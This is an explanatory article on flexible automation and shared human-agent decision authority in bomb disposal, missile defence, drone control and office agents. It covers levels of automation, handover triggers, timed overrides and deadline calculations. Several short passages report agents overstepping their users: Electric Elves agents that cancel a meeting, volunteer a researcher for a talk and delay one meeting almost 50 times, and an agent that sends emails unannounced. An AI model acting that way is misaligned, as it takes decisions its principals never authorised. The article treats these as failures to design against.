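# Flexible Automation and Joint Human-Agent Decisions in Military and Homeland Security Work

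## What are flexible automation and joint human-agent decisions?

In flexible automation, the machine's share of the work and of the decisions can change during a task. A duty may pass between a person and a machine because the person ordered the change, the machine's software triggered it, or the two agreed on it. Researchers have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, at first largely in aviation. The US Army later took up the idea for robots and drones. Bomb squads, fire services and intelligence offices also have to decide how much to leave to a machine when conditions keep changing and mistakes can kill.

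Suppose a bomb squad is called to a bag left in a railway station. A technician behind cover a hundred metres away operates a tracked robot that carries cameras, a portable X-ray set and a disrupter, a device that fires a jet of water to break a bomb apart before it can go off. The robot's software can drive, take pictures, pick out what look like wires or a battery, and suggest what to do next. Before sending the robot out, the technician has to decide what the software may do without asking. It can probably steer round a luggage trolley, but it should almost certainly not fire the disrupter on its own. Actions between these extremes are harder to decide, such as nudging the bag to see what is behind it.

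*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. Both the robot's self-levelling arm and its route-finding software meet that definition. "Agent" is a narrower term. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, uses it for software that has clear objectives, monitors its surroundings and can generate courses of action to reach those objectives. An agent may or may not have a robot body. For example, a program that sorts reports on a server can be an agent.

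A joint decision is one to which both the human and the agent contribute before it takes effect. If the software proposes two positions for the X-ray and the technician picks one, they have decided jointly. One of them decides alone when the robot brakes by itself in front of a wall or the technician steers it by hand.

### Fixed divisions of work

Designers traditionally decided in advance how to divide work between human and machine, a process called function allocation. According to Taylor and colleagues (2013) in *What to Automate*, designers fixed both the type of automation, meaning the part of the human's mental work that the machine supports (such as sensing or deciding), and its level, meaning how control is divided between the two. The result is "static" automation.

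Everyone can learn a fixed division of work, but the load on the human still varies. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a survey of research on people who direct large groups of robots, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) describe problems with giving the machine either a low or a high share of the work. When the machine's share is low, the human does most of the work and becomes overloaded. When it is high, the human has too little to do, loses track of the situation, may not notice when the automation fails, and loses skills over time.

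Static automation can also help at the wrong time. Researchers call such designs "clumsy", a term Wiener introduced in 1988. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives an example from the cockpit. When air traffic control changes the runway during the last minutes of a descent, the crew must reprogram the flight management computer just when they have the least attention to spare. A robot that drives itself across an empty concourse but needs manual steering next to the bag would be clumsy in the same way.

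### Ten levels and four stages

The usual terms for how much a machine does come from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form that most later work cites. The table paraphrases the scale and applies it to one small decision, the robot's route to the bag.

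| Level | What the computer does | The route to the bag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The technician steers by camera all the way |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen shows all passable routes |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one route, and the technician drives it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The technician accepts the route, and the robot drives it |
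| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot sets off after ten seconds unless the technician stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The robot drives, then reports its route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The robot drives, and the technician can call up the route |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it sees reason to | The robot drives, and its software selects what to report |
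| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | The robot drives, with no report and no way to intervene |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters when the operator is busy. If a radio call distracts the technician, the robot waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upward, the human has no part in the choice, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what she learns about it afterwards. Decisions are therefore joint only at levels 2 to 6, and at level 6 only if she had a real chance to look at the proposal before the time ran out.

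Level numbers mean different things on different authors' scales, so a statement that a system "operates at level 4" is hard to interpret unless the scale is named. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), who work on fleets of uncrewed naval boats at the Dutch research organisation TNO, use an eight-level scale that they adapted from NASA. At their level 4, the operator chooses among tasks that the software proposes, but if the operator doesn't choose within a preset time, the software carries out its own proposal. This would be level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

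A single level of automation is also too coarse to describe a whole robot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens observed that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it, so a designer has to decide which parts of the work to automate as well as how much. They divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

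At the railway station, the robot's level of automation might vary between stages of the task, so no single level would describe it. The robot gathers information almost entirely by itself, circling the bag, pointing its cameras and taking the X-ray. It also does much of the analysis, marking shapes on the image that resemble a detonator, but it leaves the plain image on the screen for the technician to read herself. In choosing what to do, it stays near level 3, offering a short list from which she picks: take another X-ray from the side, drag the bag into the open, or use the disrupter. In carrying out the choice, the robot may drive to its new position unaided, but it cannot fire until she presses the button.

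The level of automation also varies by function in fielded weapons. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is relatively high for gathering information, analyzing it and selecting a decision, but low for carrying out the decision, which a human controls.

Their own advice is more cautious about the third stage. They argue that gathering and analysis can be automated at a very high level, but that automation of choices involving lethal force or safety should stay at a moderate level, with the human making the final decision. They would allow an exception if designers could assure perfect reliability, which they say is rarely possible. THAAD does not quite fit this advice, though control over the launch arguably amounts to the final decision.

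This caution is based on how people respond to imperfect advice. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite an air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) in which participants identified and engaged targets with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some received information about a target's status, and others received a recommendation about its identity. The aid's errors harmed performance more when they came as recommendations. This is probably because people given only information must still weigh the options, and so may notice that something does not fit, while people given a recommendation may skip that step.

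Human-factors researchers call this error misuse, which means relying on automation when it is wrong. The opposite error, disuse, is failing to rely on automation when it is right. The technician misuses the software if she trusts its label of "harmless" and walks up to a live device. Ignoring a correctly marked second detonator because of last week's false alarms would be disuse. The remedy for one error tends to encourage the other, so a general call for "more trust" or "less trust" is of little use. Barnes and colleagues adopt Lee and See's (2004) definition, under which trust is appropriate when the human's reliance on the automation minimizes both errors.

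Better software does not necessarily prevent misuse. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that, unless an aid is perfect, making it more reliable means users see it fail less often, which encourages them to rely on it less critically when it does fail.

The four stages and ten levels are more useful as a vocabulary than for prediction. In an exchange with the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex working systems, where more than information processing affects the outcome. They also agree that the field should move away from constrained, artificial tasks. Crocoll and Coury's experiment was a laboratory task, so the advice about moderate levels, though well founded, may not apply in every setting.

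TNO's naval work shows how designers now use the stages. Van Tuijn and colleagues first built two interfaces for supervising the boats, each with one level of automation throughout, and showed them to two naval experts in a scenario of rising urgency. Neither level was the clear preference in every situation. The team then designed a mixed version, in which software gathers and interprets sensor data largely by itself and ranks possible actions. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, go ahead without approval, while safety-critical or escalatory actions need human approval. Two other experts judged this version, and the evaluation supported using different levels for different stages. This evidence is thin, because only four experts took part and the designers still call the interface a concept, but the result agrees with what Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed 25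 years earlier.

### Who starts the change

Setting a level of automation for each stage is better than setting a single level overall, but the right levels can change with the situation. A technician who wants to steer by hand in a quiet station may want automation to take over the steering when someone reports a second bag. Flexible automation allows the levels to change, and researchers classify its forms by who initiates the change.

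In adaptive automation, the system itself takes over a function when its software detects a trigger, which may be an outside event or a sign that the operator is overloaded. It hands the function back when things calm down. For example, the robot might detect that the technician has not touched the controls since the second alarm came in, and begin to hold its own position and keep its camera on the bag.

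In adaptable automation, the human chooses when to change the level of automation during a task. An aircraft autopilot is a familiar example because the pilot can engage or adjust it at any time. The technician would press a key to hand over the driving when she needs both hands for the radio and the map.

In a mixed-initiative system, human and agent share decisions in real time, and either may propose the next step or a change in who decides. Suppose a metal plate blocks the view in the first X-ray. The robot's software proposes a second shot from the left. The technician sees that this would put the robot under a damaged ceiling, so she refuses, asks for a shot from above, and takes over the arm for the last half-metre. Barnes, Chen and Hill treat mixed initiative as the broadest of the forms because such a system can contain both adaptive and adaptable functions.

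The choice between adaptive and adaptable automation involves a trade-off. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo frame it as a question of who is "in charge" of the adaptation. An adaptive system, which changes its own role, can surprise its user, and Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that truly adaptive systems might be hard to predict. Experts who value their manual skill may also resent having a computer control when they can use it. An adaptable system leaves the change to the user, which removes much of the surprise but gives her the extra task of deciding what to delegate when she is busy. Hussein and colleagues note that an overloaded operator may delegate too late or spend more time delegating than the situation allows.

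Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, favour adaptable automation and suggest a way to reduce the work it involves. They observe that people already know how to delegate to other people at whatever level of detail suits them, provided that both parties share an understanding of how the task breaks down into parts. A colleague who knows the job can follow either "Clear the bag" or "move the arm ten centimetres left". On this view, a level of automation is better understood as a task-by-task pattern of roles and permissions than as a point on a scale.

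Researchers do not use the names of these forms consistently. Barnes, Chen and Hill use "adjustable autonomy" as another term for adaptable automation, and Hussein and colleagues also limit it to changes that the human starts. Researchers on multi-agent software have used the term much more broadly, for any scheme that moves decisions between people and agents, including those in which the agent judges when to hand a decision over.

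Even the terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" overlap in some cases. Suppose the technician sets a rule before the mission that the robot takes over the driving whenever a second alarm comes in. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo treat conditions that the operator defines during planning as a mark of adaptable automation. Barnes, Chen and Hill instead describe a contract that the operator makes before the mission as the safeguard that keeps adaptive automation under human control. It seems clearest to classify the system by what triggers the change during the mission. By that test the technician's system is adaptive, because the alarm triggers the change even though she wrote the rule.

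### A subordinate that takes the initiative

If either the human or the agent can start a change, one of them must have the final say when they disagree. The Army Research Laboratory gives it to the human. Barnes, Chen and Hill write that the word "autonomy" may be misleading in a military setting, since its dictionary meaning is freedom from outside control. They argue that no combat system has that freedom, because the battlefield is uncertain and human life is at stake. The agent is autonomous only in the sense that it can generate its own courses of action. It remains "always subordinate to its human supervisor", as a soldier is to a commander.

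A subordinate agent can still act on its own. The Army encourages soldiers to show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their orders, and Barnes, Chen and Hill would give agents similar freedom. A vehicle may swerve to avoid a collision without waiting for permission, and a human may take back control to keep it from harming friendly troops. The laboratory's test agent, RoboLeader, is an example of the ordinary case. In simulated convoy missions, it monitored several vehicles and suggested a new route when something unexpected happened, while a human operator supervised it.

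The FAA standard takes much the same position for civil systems. The user must stay in command, partly because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail, and the automation plays a "subservient" role. But the standard also says that automation should not overrule the user unless there is too little time for the user to decide. Barnes, Chen and Hill call the same difficulty a "conundrum of control", because a human may be unable to approve each of the agent's decisions in fast-changing conditions. Designers can work around this, for example with prepared plans or deadlines after which the machine acts, but each method requires the human to make part of the decision earlier, when she knows less about the situation.

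This combination of initiative and subordination requires continuous communication. If the roles never changed, a supervisor could brief the agent once and inspect the results. But Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) argue in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a later report from the same laboratory, that roles mostly cannot be assigned beforehand in a changing environment. Shifting authority during a mission is safe only if both sides always know who has it. For example, if the software has just returned the controls to a technician who believes the robot is still holding its position, nobody is steering the robot.

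The human and the agent also have to share the content of their decisions, because each knows things the other does not. The agent may have precise methods for a narrow technical problem, while the human better understands political consequences and aims that have changed since the briefing. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that has chosen a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The human can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and then judge its revised plan, or can propose sending a drone instead and let the agent work out the implications. Either way, information passes in both directions, with the human as the "senior partner". If the agent did not report the delay, the human would have no reason to intervene, and the agent would keep following a plan that no longer served its purpose unless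 it received the new priority.

The comparison with a soldier has limits. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues warn that human teams are only a metaphor for teams of humans and agents. A good soldier guesses what the commander will want to know and reports it unprompted. They wrote in 2019 that agents lack the insight into other minds needed to make such guesses, so humans and agents have to communicate more information explicitly. Language models have since made it far easier to talk to a machine, but fluency alone does not enable an agent to recognize that a bridge has become urgent.

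Human and agent can stay in continuous communication with little dialogue. Barnes, Chen and Hill note that military operations call for as little communication as possible, and that human and agent need less dialogue the more closely their understanding of the task matches. A status light or a changed line on a map may be enough. The supervisor still needs a way to learn of a change in time to act on it, and a way to send new orders back.

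Jobs differ in how much flexible automation and joint decision-making they need. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024) draws on work by Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues, who tie the right form of partnership to the complexity of the task, the time available for a decision and the certainty of the information. Bomb disposal, firefighting and intelligence triage make good test cases because they differ widely in danger, time pressure and volume of information. Intelligence triage is the sorting of incoming reports and images by urgency and value before an analyst studies them. A bomb technician deals with one lethal object and can often wait. A fire commander has minutes to decide, using the uncertain and incomplete information that Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx describe as typical of first responders' work in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development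 of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*. An analyst usually works in safety but has more material than anyone could read.

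## How does authority pass between human and agent during a mission?

In what the US Air Force calls flexible autonomy, control of a single task or an entire vehicle may pass between an airman and an autonomous system. Someone has to set a protocol beforehand for when control may pass and for decision precedence, meaning whose choice stands when human and agent could both decide. Barnes, Chen and Hill write that the protocol may give precedence to the human, the agent or both together, and that it may cover a single mission or apply in general.

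Designers can choose among four main ways to pass authority between human and agent. Software can change the division of work when it detects a trigger that the operator approved before the mission. The operator can call a prepared plan and leave the details to the agent. The agent can give her a fixed time to stop it from acting. Or it can ask her a question and decide for itself if she doesn't answer. All four depend on people's predictions, for example about workload, which tasks will come up or how fast the operator will answer. When those predictions are wrong, authority goes to the wrong party.

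### Triggers agreed before the mission

In adaptive automation the system starts the transfer of authority, so the human has to exercise control before the mission. Barnes, Chen and Hill describe a pre-mission contract that sets whose decisions take precedence. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for Army helicopter pilots, let its users allocate automation in advance for specified conditions.

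The contract has to name the tasks that may pass between human and agent. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an "automation matrix" for choosing them. The matrix lists the soldier's tasks and the possible ways to automate each one, then weights them by factors such as importance, connection to other tasks and expected workload. A simple algorithm combines the weights into a single priority number.

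The contract also has to specify the trigger, and the simplest kind is an event. In an aircraft's defence system, the start of a "pop-up" weapon delivery sequence might switch on all the defensive measures at once. In an experiment with military air traffic controllers, software that advised on descent paths came on when traffic density passed a threshold. Event triggers fit easily into tactics and doctrine because planners can write them down beforehand. But they work only for events that planners foresaw, and they fire whether the operator is struggling or coping well.

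Performance triggers shift authority according to how well the individual operator is performing. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which participants supervised a drone and a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that changed. Software took over identifying targets in the drone's pictures for participants who noticed fewer than half of the changes, while those who noticed more than half kept doing it themselves. The missed changes served as a sign that a participant was losing track of the situation.

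A system can also measure physical signs, such as the operator's heart rate or pupil size. Or it can use a model of the operator to predict the points in a mission where people usually do badly, and switch the automation on at those points for everyone. Hybrid systems combine several of these methods.

*A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, by DeKoven and Murphy, describes a hybrid system that Soar Technology built for the Army around 2006. Its Adjustable Autonomy Module compares the operator's keystrokes and spoken commands with a prepared model of her task to infer what she is trying to do. It combines this inference with outside events, such as a new threat, and reports on the state of the system. It then produces a table that assigns each subsystem a level of autonomy for each current task, and another program turns the table into commands for the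 vehicles. DeKoven and Murphy ruled out full automation for some functions, such as the decision to open fire.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that adaptive systems should at first leave decision authority with the operator. When a trigger fires, the software could ask for permission to take over a task, or announce that it will do so unless she overrides it. To protect the crew, they would allow set responses without permission. If the trigger is a sign of overload, a permission request gives the operator one more message to answer, so an announcement may suit her better. But if she misses the announcement, the change still goes through.

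Timing is the most obvious weakness. Performance measures take tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, so the automation may step in after the difficult stretch is over. By then it may be taking away a task the operator is handling well again. Bodily measures react faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they could work in rugged field conditions. A single threshold could also make control oscillate. The automation takes over when the operator falls below it, hands the task back when she rises above it, and takes over again when she falls. Designers can reduce this by setting a higher threshold for handing the task back than for taking it away.

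Measurement can add to a soldier's workload. For example, watching a map for changed icons is an extra duty if its main purpose is to give the software a score. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore suggest taking the measure from a task the soldier already has to do.

People may also object to a change they did not start. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used the general-purpose software agent OpenClaw, cites research by Adam and colleagues, who found that users of information systems felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves, and that delegation started by the system could provoke resistance. The students reported surprise when OpenClaw wrote files or sent emails without warning. These findings are only suggestive for military use, because a soldier who chose the trigger herself has more reason to accept the change than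 a student whose assistant suddenly sends an email.

Advance agreements matter most where humans and agents cannot communicate. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), from TNO, give the example of a naval crew that hunts sea mines with a swarm of underwater vehicles. The crew has ample time to prepare, but water limits communication once the vehicles are at work, and a vehicle may have to solve a problem without being able to consult the crew. The work agreements therefore have to allow for unexpected situations. Nobody can list all of these, so the agreements probably have to consist largely of limits and default actions, such as "surface and wait" or "never touch an object you cannot classify".

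DeKoven and Murphy wrote in 2006 that researchers agreed little on which information or algorithms were best for shifting autonomy. Later research has not settled the question. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers from 2007 to 2024 that involved human participants, and concluded that researchers often don't look closely enough at how teams adapt.

### Calling a play

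Adaptable automation avoids surprising the human by letting her decide when authority shifts, but she then needs a quick way to shift it. The best-developed method is the play, which, as in team sport, is a named plan that human and agent both know beforehand, so a short call can start many actions.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a prototype control station that works this way. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports its use with a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. A single operator directs vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water.

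*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes what happens when an operator wants a building watched from the air. She might first receive the task in a chat message. She calls the air surveillance play and gives the location. An agent recommends a vehicle, taking into account each one's travel time and fuel use. A separate algorithm plans the best route to the building that avoids no-fly zones. While the play runs, monitoring software tracks its progress and alerts her if, for example, the vehicle will be late.

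The operator can change the plan or reject it entirely. The software only recommends a vehicle, so she can choose another, perhaps because she knows she will need the fast drone elsewhere in ten minutes. IMPACT's interfaces support a wide range of control. At one end, she names only the play and the place, and the software fills in everything else. When an alert comes in, the decision returns to her, and she can accept the late arrival, send a different vehicle or drop the task.

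Under this mechanism the operator decides what should happen and where, and the software determines which vehicle goes and how. This works only if the play's name refers to the same actions in the software as it does for the operator. The software also needs correct data on fuel, positions and no-fly zones, because the operator doesn't check these when calling a play.

The plan can fail when no play fits. Suppose a guard wants a drone to watch a parked van without the driver noticing. If the surveillance play has no setting for concealment, the route planner may send the drone straight over the van because that is the best route by its measures. The guard can edit the route or fly the drone by hand, but this takes far longer than calling a play. Designers are least likely to have prepared plays for unusual events, which may also leave her the least time to improvise.

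Delegation also creates work. Someone who has called six plays has to remember what each was for, which have finished and who is responsible for the rest. IMPACT has a display called the Task Manager to help with this. Frost and colleagues studied it with 24 participants, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. Participants rated its overall look and feel 4.38 out of 5 and its ordering of tasks by priority 4.46, but they wanted to see a task's status without opening a window, to see more easily which plays belonged to which task, and to see at a glance how the work was divided.

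The designers responded by adding a bar under each task that fills as its parts are completed, a shared colour for a task and its plays, and a column for each person's tasks. They had not tested the new version when they published. The requests suggest that keeping track of tasks takes up much of a delegating operator's attention, although the study measured opinions of the display, not time spent on tracking. Frost and colleagues also planned to study whether one operator could "borrow" another's vehicle for a set period, which would add transfers of authority between humans to those between human and software.

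### Override until a cut-off

An operator facing an incoming missile may have no time to call a play or answer a request. Barnes, Chen and Hill describe dividing authority by time in such cases. The operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the missile defences act automatically.

Suppose radar detects a missile 40 seconds away from a ship whose defences need 15 seconds to stop it. The system targets the missile and starts a 25-second countdown, during which the operator can cancel the engagement, for instance if she recognises a friendly aircraft. If she does nothing, the system fires. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the time limit depends mostly on the missile's speed, not the designer's choice.

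Barnes, Chen and Hill do not name a weapon that works exactly like this, and THAAD does not, since a human controls its launch, so their account is better read as describing a design than a particular system. Ships face the same time pressure. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends naval vessels against incoming missiles, as a high-risk case where time is extremely short.

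The most important choice in this mechanism is what happens if the human does not respond. In missile defence, the weapon fires unless the human stops it, because a missed interception could sink the ship. US policy requires the opposite for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Barnes, Chen and Hill quote the 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which says that if such a platform loses communications, its weapon may not select and engage targets that an authorized human had not already selected. A lost opportunity to fire is less serious than an attack on the wrong people, which cannot be undone.

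A timed override depends on correct estimates of when the threat will arrive and how long a person needs to judge it. The 25 seconds in the example include the time to notice the alarm, find the right track on the screen and understand it. If five missiles appear together, the operator has only five seconds for each. She keeps her formal right to override all of them, but she may have time to examine only one.

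### Asking with a deadline

When physics does not set the time limit, a designer has to choose it. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out how to do this after trouble with the Electric Elves, an office system at their institute. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which reached its user through workstations and handheld devices. It rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and offered its user as a speaker. Friday often had to estimate whether its user would be on time for a meeting, because although the user usually knew, constant questions would have been a nuisance.

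At first, Friday learned from its user's answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left colleagues sitting in a meeting room when none came. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This helped at first, but around-the-clock use led to some dramatic mistakes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it into a wrong choice. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

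Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single fixed handover is too rigid, whichever side receives control. They proposed transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers with a time limit on each. Such a sequence can also include steps that buy time, such as postponing the meeting. The simplest useful strategy is to ask the human and let the agent decide at time T if no answer has come. Its expected value is:

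EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[H − W(t)] dt + [1 − P(T)][A − W(T)]

H is the value of the human's decision, A is the value of the agent's decision, and W(t) is the value lost by delaying until time t. p(t) is the probability density of the human's response time, and P(T) is the probability that she has answered by time T. The integral covers the cases in which she answers before the deadline T, each worth H minus the value lost by waiting for her answer. The remaining term covers the cases in which she does not answer by then, each worth A minus W(T).

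Scerri and colleagues give this formula for a strategy they write as eA, where e is any person or agent that receives control first. The expected quality of the two decisions, EQ_e^d(t) and EQ_A^d(T), may change over time, and H and A above are the special case in which it stays constant. Their P_⊤(t) is a density despite its capital letter, so it corresponds to p(t), and its integral from T to infinity equals 1 − P(T). They instead use H and A as names for the human and the agent, so H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide".

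The following numbers are illustrative. An agent that routes a supply convoy asks its supervisor whether to take the bridge or the ford while the lorries wait at the roadside. Her choice would be worth 10 points and the agent's own choice 6. Her response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 minutes. A delay of t minutes subtracts 0.1t² points, because a stationary convoy is easier to find and attack the longer it stays.

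The best deadline for the supervisor's decision is 5 minutes, which makes the strategy worth about 7.7 points, compared with 6 if the agent decides at once and 6.8 if it waits indefinitely. With the 5-minute deadline, the supervisor makes the decision about 71 percent of the time.

The best deadline is the point after which waiting loses more than it gains. Answers arrive at a rate of 0.25 per minute, and an answer is worth 4 points more than the agent's own choice, so waiting gains an average of 1 point per minute. The loss from delay grows by 0.2t points per minute, which reaches 1 at 5 minutes, so the deadline is 5 minutes. In general, the best deadline is the time T at which the rate of gain, p(T)/[1 − P(T)] × (H − A), equals W′(T), the rate at which the loss from delay grows.

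The table shows the expected value of several deadlines. In the last column, the only change is that the supervisor takes 20 minutes to answer on average, perhaps because she has left her desk.

| Deadline | Value if she answers in 4 minutes on average | Value if she answers in 20 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 minute | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 minutes | 7.6 | 5.7 |
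| 5 minutes | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 8 minutes | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| No deadline | 6.8 | −70 |

With the 4-minute supervisor, setting the deadline two or three minutes off makes almost no difference. Misjudging her response time does far more harm. An agent that allows 5 minutes for someone who needs 20 scores 4.8 points, less than if it had never asked. The best deadline for the slower supervisor is only 1 minute, and even then asking gains very little. The 70-point loss without a deadline occurs because the penalty for delay in the example grows forever. Scerri and colleagues instead assume that it stops growing at some point, as it would once the meeting is over.

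Response times varied widely in the Electric Elves. Users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation, an hour to answer one on a handheld, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. The agent, Friday, therefore had to change its strategy when its user left the office. The fixed five-minute limit worked well when the agent's decision was about as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's was about ten times better.

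If each minute of delay loses the same number of points, c, so that W(t) = ct, and the response time is still exponential, the agent needs no deadline. Waiting still gains 1 point per minute in the convoy example. If c is less than 1, waiting is as worthwhile in the hundredth minute as in the first, so the agent should wait until the supervisor answers. If c is more than 1, waiting is never worthwhile, so the agent should not ask. More generally, the agent should ask and wait when H − A is greater than c times the mean response time. Scerri and colleagues reach the corresponding result in their own model, where a user who has control should keep it indefinitely if the losses from waiting do not accelerate and the chance of a response stays constant.

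This result depends heavily on the exponential distribution, under which someone who has been silent for an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as someone who has just received the question. On a battlefield, a long silence may mean the radio is broken or the supervisor is hurt. The chance of an answer then falls as the silence continues, and a deadline makes sense again even if each additional minute of delay does the same harm.

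The agent can also delay the decision. Suppose the convoy can hide in a wood after 5 minutes, which resets the growing penalty for delay to its starting rate. The agent then faces the original choice again, worth 7.7 points if it asks and 6 if it decides, so hiding is worthwhile if it loses less than about 1.7 points. But if there is still no answer after another 5 minutes, hiding is again the better choice by the same calculation, and so on without end. The Friday agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times made a similar mistake. It correctly applied a rule it had learned, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everybody else.

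Scerri and colleagues let the penalty for each delay rise with the number of earlier delays, so the agent eventually stops delaying. They also show that no single number of delays is best in all situations. In the example they plot, a delay is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because it is wasted if the user will almost certainly not reply and hardly needed if the user will reply in a moment anyway.

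To run such strategies, they used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent may face, the actions it can take, the probable results of each action, and the gains and losses. An algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. In the basic version, a situation consists of who has control, whether an answer has come, and the time. Friday could transfer control, wait, or change the schedule, which carried a penalty.

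Some users also wanted guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that let a user forbid or require specific actions. A military agent would need these even more. A constraint can rule out an attack even when waiting would do so much harm that an expected-value calculation might favor attacking.

Scerri and colleagues report that the Markov version made many thousands of consistently sensible decisions about autonomy over several months. This is the designers' own judgement, and a bad decision in their office meant a missed meeting or lunch. The calculation also needs estimates that are hard to obtain in the field: how good the agent's decision would be, how good the human's would be, and how fast harm grows while everyone waits.

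### A supervising agent over many machines

All of these mechanisms become harder to use when one person directs many machines. Researchers estimate how many she can handle from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without her attention, and interaction time, which is how long she must spend on it when it needs her. If each robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs her for one, she could in theory serve ten robots. Barnes, Chen and Hill object that such estimates help only if the need for attention is predictable, and in combat it often isn't, because four robots may meet obstacles in the same minute.

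A hierarchy of agents reduces the number of machines the human must manage directly. Barnes, Chen and Hill describe networks in which local agents operate the vehicles and report to supervising agents, which deal with the human at the top. RoboLeader was a supervising agent of this kind. Suppose a bridge is closed in front of one of eight vehicles. That vehicle's agent reports the closure, and the supervising agent compares routes for all eight and sends the human one proposal for the whole convoy. The human approves or changes the proposal, making one decision instead of as many as eight, and the supervising agent sends instructions to the local agents.

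The network can also reorganise itself if an agent is disabled or the mission changes. But Barnes, Chen and Hill warn that a single person must still be able to manage the assets below her, and a hierarchy raises the number she can manage without removing the limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the management term "span of control" for the same problem, and leaves open how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

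In a hierarchy, the human sees only what the supervising agent passes up, so she never sees a report that the agent wrongly treats as minor. Mistakes can also travel down the hierarchy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* draws a parallel with the "authority gradient" in human organisations, where a large difference in rank can keep junior staff from raising concerns about a request. Agents biased towards following instructions or pleasing whoever gives them might likewise carry out a bad order without objecting. In the convoy, the lead vehicle's agent could detect that the new road is flooded and still drive into it. The designer therefore has to give lower agents a way to refuse an order or report past their supervisor, and decide when they may use it.

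### Managers that learn when to hand over control

In the mechanisms above, people write most of the rules. Several recent projects instead train software to decide who should be in control. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, trained a software manager for a simulated car with a human driver and an automated one. Only one drives at a time, and the manager does not intervene until that driver violates a constraint, for example by driving too fast or too close to another vehicle. It then chooses who drives next, and may choose the same driver again.

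The manager learned by reinforcement learning, trying out choices and receiving rewards when the team did well and penalties when the manager had to step in. It learned to prefer one driver when that driver was clearly better. When the two were more evenly matched, the managed team in some cases scored up to about 187 percent of what the better driver scored alone.

For these results, Fuchs and colleagues assume that both drivers have already learned the task and that one can take over completely from the other. The manager also acts only after a violation, which may be acceptable in a simulator. Near an unexploded bomb, however, the designer would have to set the constraints well short of real danger.

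*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) presents a mathematical model that includes two practical complications. Each switch of control carries a penalty, which discourages repeated handovers, and switching takes time. The human can make a switch more likely but cannot set exactly when it happens. The model alternates between a reliable mode with a high operating cost, in which a human does the work with the help of checks, and an autonomous mode, in which a fixed AI system carries on regardless of the disturbance it causes. Constant human control gave the highest final quality and the highest operating cost, while constant AI control gave the lowest of both. The learned switching policy fell between them on both measures and, on the paper's point estimates, did better overall than either. The AI system in this model never learns from its mistakes, so the result is little evidence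 about agents that improve during a mission.

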